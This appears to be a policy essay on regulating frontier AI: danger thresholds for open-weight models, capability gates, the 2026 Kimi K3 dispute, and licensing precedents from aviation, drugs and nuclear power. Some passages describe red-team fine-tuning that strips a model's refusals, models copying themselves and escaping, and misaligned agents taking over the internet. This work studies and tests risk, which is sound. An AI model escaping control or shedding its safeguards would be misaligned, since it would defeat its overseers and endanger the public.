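Coverage thresholds determine which developers have duties. Many safety advocates also want a danger threshold, under which developers could release most open-weight models freely and would have to withhold only those with dangerous capabilities. If few models are dangerous, the public would keep most of the benefits of openness and the rule would add little to anyone's power.

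This position is older than the current dispute. In 2023, Seger and colleagues opposed open release only for some highly capable models. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* proposed tiers of release based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". Papadatos of SaferAI likewise objects only to open-sourcing dangerous capabilities.

Other independent advocates want wider limits. Keep The Future Human proposes caps on compute, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence. Both measures would stop the largest training runs whether or not the developer meant to publish the weights, so a model could be illegal even if it hadn't failed any test of danger.

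### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on early benchmarks. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

Within days, officials in Washington were again discussing restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration had considered several the year before, including putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a license, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea.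 Sacks wrote that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

The White House then backed open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept sanctions "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen's a16z, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, 2026. They argue that open weights strengthen competition, which prevents the gains from AI from ending up "in a few hands", and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers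 to avoid "premature restrictions", but the letter doesn't indicate when restrictions would no longer be premature.

Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 235 corporate signatories by August 2. Google and OpenAI had joined after first staying out, but Anthropic never signed. The signatories listed in an August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* also include Baker's firm, Atreides Management.

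Amodei explained why on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In the statement that calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect his own industry from competition, he argued, but it wouldn't stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He asked for three measures instead:

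- tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

The feared ban hasn't happened. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

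### Techdirt's objection to Anthropic's conditions

Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, thinks Amodei's proposals would undo his concession to open models. In its paraphrase, Anthropic opposes banning open models but would ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". It asks why it matters whether a developer got dangerous capabilities through distillation if the government tests models for those capabilities anyway. It concludes that the crackdown would only hobble cheaper competitors without improving safety. It also warns that mandatory testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

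According to his statement, Amodei wants the crackdown on distillation mainly because he fears that an authoritarian state will overtake the United States. Testing models for hacking or biological skills does nothing to prevent that.

But Techdirt's objection doesn't depend on his motive. Chip controls and a distillation crackdown would weaken Chinese models whether or not they are dangerous, and most of the best open models are Chinese. Amodei credits distillation with keeping Chinese developers near the frontier, so a successful crackdown would leave people who rely on open models further behind. Mandatory testing is the only one of his three measures that applies a danger threshold, so someone could accept the threshold and reject the other two measures.

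### How a capability gate would work

A capability gate is a test that a model must pass before its developer may publish the weights. The most detailed design is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026, a voluntary guide by Concordia AI and Z.ai. Concordia AI is an independent safety organization, while Z.ai makes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in where the threshold is set.

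Models would be tested before release for skills that could contribute to mass harm. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the American developer Reflection examined biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before releasing its first open model. Concordia AI and Z.ai would apply the full procedure only to models near the frontier in a dangerous field, and would give models well below it a simplified evaluation.

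Developers can run the tests themselves, but they have a reason to want their models to pass. Reflection also used outside evaluators. Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did the testing for K3. They published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to make the company wait.

The result of a test also depends on the baseline. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model. The most capable closed models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. K3 was therefore a clear advance on other open models but well behind closed ones. But the closed models were tested with their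 safeguards switched off, which made them more useful to an attacker than the versions the public can buy. A regulator who used those scores as the baseline would underestimate how much K3 added to what attackers could already do.

The gate also has to account for changes users make after release. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure applies only to the model as released, and users can train refusals away. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore want evaluators to have full access to the weights and to test the most dangerous version a capable attacker could produce.

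A model then falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it may offer restricted access, for example to vetted researchers or through its own service, while it considers a wider release. In the red zone, it suspends the release until a new evaluation. If evaluators move a model to the red zone after its release, nobody can recall it, and other people have to prepare for its misuse.

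Concordia AI and Z.ai also set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block some of them. This is sensible risk management, but it means that a rule that tests both kinds of model can still restrict open ones more, since a company may be allowed to sell access to a model whose weights nobody may publish.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

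OpenAI used such a gate in August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

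*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of expert attackers who could spend millions of dollars on computing power but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, with little loss of ability. Then they gave it extra training in biology and, separately, in hacking.

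On one of OpenAI's own tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below "High". It scored lower than o3 on the other tests and was slightly ahead of other open models in biology overall. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and without hints neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated attacks on a network. An internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model fell short of "High", and OpenAI published the weights.

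In its test, OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. But its researchers used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model than they did.

A realistic test also requires the tester to spend about as much as an attacker would. A few million dollars is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but a small developer that gives its models away would struggle to pay it. That supports Techdirt's worry about testing, unless a public body covers the cost or the testing requirement applies only to models near the frontier.

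### When ordinary models reach the line

The main difficulty with a danger threshold is that models keep improving. A fixed threshold that covers only exceptional models today will cover ordinary ones later, and eventually every open model that can compete with closed ones.

Open models may already have crossed the danger threshold in biology. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having "High" capability in biology in July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, comparable open models probably existed by about May 2026. That date is a rough guess, because the lag in biology may differ from the lag in general ability. But a rule that set the limit at OpenAI's "High" threshold might well exclude the best open models of late 2026.

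Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A danger threshold set at that ability would have kept the model's weights from everyone, including defenders.

Suppose that open models are four months behind closed ones when they reach the danger threshold, that both kinds improve at a steady rate, and that danger rises in step with general ability. The table shows how far the best legal open model would then be behind the best closed one.

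| Rule for models above the line | When open models reach the line | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Two-week delay | 4 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Six-month delay | 4 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| No release | 4 months | 16 months | 28 months |

If the threshold stayed fixed and models above it were never released, the gap between open models and the most capable closed ones would grow by a month every month. Amodei's "public good" would still exist, but fewer and fewer people would have reason to use it. The threshold position would then no longer be an answer to Howard's objection to unequal access.

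### Alternatives to a fixed line

A regulator could judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds, instead of by how capable the model is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of keeping weights closed, calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers have a substitute for only one of them, or if defenders can respond faster to one of them.

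But the baseline matters even more here. If the regulator compares open models with closed ones, the open models will nearly always pass, because they are nearly always less capable. If it compares them with other open models and allows no increase in danger, it freezes them at their present level, as a fixed threshold would, until a developer outside its reach publishes a better one. An American rule of this kind would let American open models match Chinese ones but never surpass them. Allowing a small increase with each release avoids the freeze, but the increases add up. OpenAI's researchers therefore recommended considering absolute risk as well, which brings back the fixed threshold.

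Z.ai tried a delayed release in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. The company postponed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organizations have to register to use the models most capable of hacking.

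A delay with a fixed end date is probably the best reply to the concentration charge, because the company can't keep postponing the release. Two weeks is very short, though, given how slowly open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported. A delay of several months would help defenders more, and the table suggests that open models could remain useful. The longer delay would help less in biology, where defenses take longer to build.

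Concordia AI and Z.ai base the danger threshold partly on how well society can withstand an attack, so a capability that is too dangerous now may become acceptable later. Open models can help strengthen society's defenses. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions after the Hugging Face break-in. But the threshold rises only if defenses improve faster than models do, and someone has to judge whether they have.

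A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Its strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite evidence that filtered models resist malicious retraining far better than models made safe after training, and that filtering doesn't harm unrelated abilities.

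If filtering works on large models, it breaks the link between general ability and danger that the table depends on, so a very capable open model could pass the gate. But it is far from certain that filtering works at that scale. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores, although this is much milder than removing the data. Users can also supply the missing knowledge, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. And filtering is likely to work better for biology than for software, because a model that writes and repairs code well has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

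### Gold's opposite proposal

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, wants to use open weights to slow AI down. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay on slowing frontier development. Gold (2026) replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario*, proposing a different law, which would require any model that a company offers to the public to be open-weight. Under it, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it launched the model.

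Gold believes that ordinary regulation always ends in capture, because only the frontier companies understand the technology well enough to help write the rules, and only they can afford to comply as the rules multiply. He says a requirement to publish has "nothing in it to game or dodge". He doesn't explain why it would slow the race, but the likely reason is that if any cloud company could sell access to Fable, Anthropic would earn less from it and have less to spend on the next model.

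The proposal does more to address the concentration charge than a capability gate does, but it has no danger threshold, so a model that helped novices make a pathogen would become public on the day it went on sale. The proposal would also narrow the gap between competitors, which Bostrom thought would make them less careful.

Gold's law is also easier to dodge than he suggests. It exempts models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. The public would get the weights of every model on the market, but customers and outside researchers couldn't examine the more powerful model the developer kept.

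## Aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as precedents for licensing

A capability gate works only if someone has the authority to stop a release, and Howard feared that whoever held that authority would be dangerously powerful. Advocates often reply that democracies already give agencies this kind of authority over other dangerous technologies. The United States has certified aircraft since 1927, reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938 and licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, and Americans have continued to vote governments out of office.

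That is a reasonable answer to the fear of tyranny, but it doesn't address the fear of oligopoly. Two companies make nearly all the world's large airliners, so the aircraft precedent does little to reassure someone who worries that a few companies will control AI.

### Altman's agency and Amodei's plan

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission has to license it. He asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether AI tools should need licenses too, and Altman agreed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman's plan had three parts:

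- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
- Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves and escape.
- Independent experts would audit compliance.

Altman didn't want the rules to hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers, and he didn't think the models of 2023 needed licenses. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked for "licensing or registration requirements", which is vaguer, since registering a model may only mean telling the agency about it. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticizes AI companies, preferred the approach of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires developers to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. IBM's representative opposed a new agency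 and wanted rules on particular uses of AI.

Three years later, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough to justify more than transparency rules. He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which a government agency or authorized private evaluators would test the most capable models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks.

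The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Unlike SB 53, the rules would place no duties on smaller companies. The compute threshold is also lower, so the rules would probably cover the efficient Claude models that SB 53 misses.

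The framework offers legislators several safeguards against political favoritism and overreach. They could require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself. They could also let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal to a court on a fast schedule. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

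These safeguards matter because the government has already held back models with no such system in place. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to wait for approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) treats the two cases as a policy for the whole industry.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators still disagreed about who should run the tests and hadn't published the bill's text.

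### How approval works

The table compares the American systems with Anthropic's framework. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors.

| | Airliners | New drugs | Reactors | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | The design, the production process and each aircraft | Each drug, for a stated use | Construction and operation at a given site | Nothing in advance |
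| Who tests | The manufacturer, with checks by the FAA | The company, in trials the FDA reviews | The applicant, with NRC analysis and inspections | The developer and an independent evaluator |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The manufacturer | The company | The applicant | Largely the agency, especially if it has to sue |
| How approval ends | The FAA grounds the aircraft or suspends its certificate | The FDA withdraws approval, or the company stops selling | The NRC orders a shutdown or revokes the license | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on models already in use |

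Despite Amodei's comparison, Anthropic's framework is much milder than aircraft certification. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA approves it, whereas a developer could release a model unless the agency had found a violation. This makes the plan less of a threat to competition, but it also makes aviation's safety record weaker evidence that the plan would work.

### Airliners and the 737 MAX

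American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification is part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of earlier accidents.

Airbus and Boeing dominate the market mostly because airliners are expensive to develop. A new one can cost well over $10 billion, and the manufacturer must sell hundreds to recover the money. Canada's Bombardier got its C Series jet certified, so licensing didn't keep it out of the market. But the program had nearly ruined the company, and in 2018 Bombardier handed control of it to Airbus practically for free. Light aircraft also need FAA approval, yet dozens of companies make them.

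Certification does favor incumbents in one respect. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply for an amended certificate, and regulators focus their review on the changes, but a newcomer has no approved design to amend. Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, which derives from a 1960s airliner, although the FAA describes the changes from the previous version as major.

One change was flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor failed. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, as NBC Bay Area reported.

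The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The Senate Commerce Committee said that while the FAA was recertifying the plane, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure.

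The FAA relies on manufacturers to do much of its work. A unit inside Boeing, for example, can carry out certification tasks on the agency's behalf. The evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would be more independent, since they couldn't have a financial interest in the developer. But if legislators chose the safeguard that limits the AI regulator to specific violations, the regulator couldn't act on its own assessment of a model's risk, even if it saw a danger that the evaluator had missed.

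After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate each new MAX needs before delivery. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX*. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates on alternating weeks. The FAA returned the authority to Boeing in July 2026, after their inspectors had reached comparable results for eight months, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. An AI regulator could similarly check evaluators by repeating a sample of their tests.

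Boeing never lost its authority to build aircraft. Graham told Altman that a company would have an incentive to behave if an agency could put it out of business. That threat is hard to believe when only two companies make the aircraft and airlines need both. If AI ends up with two or three strong developers, a regulator may find it just as hard to revoke a license.

### The cost of approving drugs

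The best-known success of drug regulation is the FDA's handling of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had very few cases because an FDA reviewer kept asking for better evidence and never approved the drug. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

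The number of new drugs reaching Americans each year then fell by more than half. Economists disagree about how much of the drop the law caused, and some of the missing drugs probably didn't work. Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug, including failures, now range from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion, and much of this pays for trials that regulators require. So licensing itself is a much larger barrier for medicines than for airliners. Many small companies discover promising drugs and sell them to large ones that can afford the final trials.

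Amodei cites drug regulation as a precedent for regulating AI, but in the same essay he complains that American and European drug approval typically takes seven to eight years and needs reform. He defends the difference by arguing that AI poses new dangers, while drug agencies are often too pessimistic about the products they review. But the FDA presumably didn't set out to be slow, and an AI agency could develop the same habits.

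Generic drugs show how a separate route to approval can restore competition. Since 1984, companies have been able to copy a drug whose patents have expired without repeating the original trials. They have to show that their version contains the same active ingredient and reaches the bloodstream in the same way, which costs a few million dollars. Generics' share of American prescriptions has risen from about 19% in 1984 to about 90% now.

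AI could have a similar route. A cloud company that hosts an approved open-weight model is offering an exact copy, so it shouldn't need to test the model again. A developer might also get a shorter review if it could show that its new model was no more dangerous than one already on the market. This would be harder than it is for drugs, because two models with the same test scores can behave quite differently.

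### Nuclear licensing and the reactors nobody built

American commercial reactors have an excellent safety record. Even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed a reactor core, caused no known radiation deaths. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and critics of AI licensing worry about a similar standstill.

Licensing was only part of the cause, but it made the situation considerably worse. Utilities had ordered too many reactors in the early 1970s, expecting electricity demand to keep rising quickly, and they eventually canceled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its requirements while many plants were still under construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

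In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun arose after licensing, because of an unfamiliar design, poor management and the main contractor's bankruptcy. South Korea also licenses reactors but has built them far more cheaply, partly by repeating a standard design.

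Safety rules that stop construction can also cause deaths. Utilities burned more coal in the decades when they weren't building reactors, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. A nuclear regulator gets the blame for an accident but not for those deaths. Similarly, an AI regulator would have a strong reason to block a model it has doubts about, and much less reason to consider the medical research or software repairs that blocking it would prevent.

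### Where the analogy breaks down

*AI models are general-purpose.* An airliner is built for one purpose, and the FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but nobody can list everything people will do with an AI model. Amodei's plan avoids this problem by testing for only four kinds of danger, which makes the regulator's job more manageable and limits its power.

*AI models change quickly.* Drug approval would be far too slow for AI. If the cost of training to a given level of ability keeps falling at least fourfold a year, a model that cost $140 million would cost at most about $8,500 to reproduce after seven years. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator has to decide which changes require a new review, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous a wrong decision can be.

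*People can copy AI models.* When the FAA grounds an aircraft, airlines park it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model in the same way.

AI lacks settled tests. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Amodei adds that when his company set itself fixed safety requirements, minor ones could take up 95% of its compliance effort, while serious risks emerged that the requirements didn't cover.

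The FAA expects a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show that. If evaluators run 3,000 independent tests of an AI model without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. They would need about three billion such tests to show a rate below one in a billion. Aircraft engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts instead of flying that many test hours, but no comparable method exists for AI models. People who want to misuse a model will also search for the rare request that gets past its safeguards, so regulators can learn little about deliberate attacks from an average failure rate.

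The precedents are also an imperfect guide to how licensing AI would affect political freedom. An official who licenses chatbots could shape what citizens read, a power that certifying aircraft doesn't give. China has required companies to register public chatbots before launch since 2023, and its reviews cover political content. Such a system suits authoritarian rule, which is a good reason to limit an American agency to the four dangers Amodei lists.

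### Kapoor and Narayanan's objections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected licensing in the GPT-4 period. Their article *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. A government would have to monitor more and more data centers to catch them as training got cheaper, so Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most.

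Kapoor and Narayanan also think licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving fewer models in use. A single security flaw could then affect thousands of apps, and a job applicant rejected by one company's software might be rejected everywhere. The few remaining developers would have too much influence over acceptable speech and people's opinions. They could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits all build and evaluate advanced models.

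Their example of cheap training is less convincing. They estimate that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost under $1 million to train on 384 chips over two months. At the rental prices they quote, it would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. More importantly, the run used roughly 2.5 × 10^23 operations, about a fortieth of Anthropic's proposed threshold, so a rule on frontier models wouldn't have applied to it.

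Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they still expect that enforcing it would take extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied. That seems too pessimistic about large American companies, which have offices, customers and data centers that a court can reach. Their prediction is much more plausible for foreign developers, and for small groups a few years from now. A delay of a few years may still be useful if people use it to prepare, particularly in software.

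### Sacks, Kahn and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks predicted that a "DMV for AI" would cause queues and handicap the United States against China, which he thinks won't adopt the same limits.

Dean Ball explained in June that a queue for approval would be costly because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If an American model is six months ahead of foreign ones and has to wait two months for approval, its developer loses a third of its lead. American rivals in the same queue lose time too, so the main winners would be companies outside the approval system.

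A licensing review doesn't have to take long. OpenAI chose to spend more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, whereas the British and American government testers published preliminary results on Kimi K3's hacking skills within a week of its launch. A full review in four areas would take longer, and the agency would need enough experts. Without them, it can let applications pile up, as Sacks fears, or let companies check their own work, as the FAA did with Boeing.

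Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that regulation isn't the main reason the car industry is concentrated. He repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he thinks California's new law has made this less true. On China, he noted that some Chinese rules on labeling data and AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War despite strict controls on nuclear material.

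Kahn's example of cars supports a different kind of rule from the one Sacks was attacking. American carmakers themselves certify that a new model meets federal standards, without waiting for government approval, and a regulator can later test it and order a recall. The DMV mainly licenses drivers and registers vehicles, so a literal DMV for AI would license the users. Anthropic's framework is in some ways closer to the rules for carmakers than to the FAA's, because developers certify their own compliance every year and the agency steps in after a violation.

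Kahn's point about China is weaker, because labeling rules don't delay frontier models for safety tests. China's registration of chatbots is a better answer to Sacks, because it does delay their launch, though the delay does little to protect against catastrophe.

### Licenses that exclude and standards that anyone can meet

The precedents show that a democracy can give an agency the power to block dangerous products and remain a democracy. The effect of licensing on competition depends much more on how the system is designed.

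The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former FCC chairman warns that, in his experience, these licenses kept out competitors and enriched incumbents, who used their political influence to weaken the duties that came with them. The FCC also limits the radio signals that devices may emit, including toys such as Tickle Me Elmo. Rather than licenses, he wants AI standards similar to these limits, enforced by a new federal agency and applied to every developer, not just the largest.

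Radio licenses exclude people partly because two stations can't share a frequency in the same place. AI has no such limit, and neither Altman nor Amodei proposed a maximum number of developers. If every company that passes the tests may release its model, the law makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market but doesn't reserve it for anyone.

That burden depends partly on fees and deadlines, which get little attention in the debate. The NRC has charged reactor developers roughly $300 for each hour it spends on a review, so a slow review is also expensive. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug but waives the fee for a small company's first application. In 2025 the president ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. An AI agency would need a far shorter deadline, and the law would have to specify what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval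 would protect newcomers from delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through when the agency is short of staff.

Some AI proposals give officials much more discretion than any of these systems do. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support, would require a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new cabinet secretary would define "advanced", could change the definition over time, and would have complete access to developers' data centers and computer systems. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. Aircraft certification is a poor precedent for this bill, because an aircraft manufacturer can read the standards before it starts work and knows that a design meeting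 them will get a certificate.

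## Regulation as a check on powerful AI companies

The permit in the Ban Superintelligence Act would give a cabinet secretary wide discretion over frontier AI. A few company executives have that discretion now. They decide when to train a more capable model, how much testing is enough and who may use the result, and voters can't remove them. Some advocates therefore answer that power over AI is already concentrated, and that law is how everyone else can limit it.

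Several decisions in autumn 2026 depended entirely on these executives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. These may have been good decisions, but each company made its own without outside approval and can reverse them the same way. Executives can also be too lax about safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns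 about security months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei makes a version of this reply. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger the public (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His argument is mainly about safety, while Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, comes closer to the argument about power. Pascal wants liability and regulation because developers make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

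The reply is incomplete, though, because when a law takes a decision away from an executive, somebody else has to make it. If one official now makes it alone, power may be as concentrated as before.

### Who gets the decision

| Duty | What the company can no longer decide alone | Who gains a say |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whether outsiders learn of a failure | Regulators, and the public if they publish the reports |
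| Whistleblower protection | Whether staff may reveal a danger | Employees |
| Liability | Whether victims receive compensation | Courts and the people harmed |
| Audits by outsiders with a legal right of access | Whether anyone checks its safety claims | Auditors, and whoever reads their reports |
| Audits that the company commissions | Very little | Mostly the company |
| Joint industry standards | What it promises, since rivals must agree | The leading companies as a group |

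Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and liability rules are a better answer to the fear of state control than licensing, because they spread decisions among many people and don't require companies to get an official's permission before releasing a model.

Liability is already having some effect. A nonprofit and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. But courts act mostly after the harm, and payment can't undo a harm like a pandemic. A company also can't pay more than it owns. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few developers could pay for.

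Joint standards are the duty most likely to increase the power of the leading companies. The American electrical code is a well-known example. In 1980 the association that publishes the code considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Makers of steel conduit, who said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to this campaign. The worry about fumes may have been reasonable, but the makers of a competing product decided the outcome.

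### Stigler's theory of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can give an industry four things: subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help fixing prices. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect the roads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

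The interests that Sacks described can be very lopsided. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five AI companies by a combined $1 billion and costs 200 million users the same total amount. Each company gains $200 million and can hire lobbyists, while each user loses $5 and probably never hears of the rule.

Frontier AI rules could supply three of the four favors that Stigler said industries seek from government. Licensing can limit new competitors, and restrictions on open-weight models suppress a substitute for the incumbents' products. An agreement to slow development can work much like price fixing, because rivals stop competing to improve their products.

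But Stigler's theory also explains why an industry would fight rules that cost it money, so it gives no general reason to prefer an unregulated market. It also doesn't imply that every regulator is captured. His colleague Sam Peltzman later argued that politicians usually divide the benefits between the industry and other groups whose votes they need. Critics who cite Stigler still have to show which companies gain from a particular rule, and how.

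### Evidence about motives

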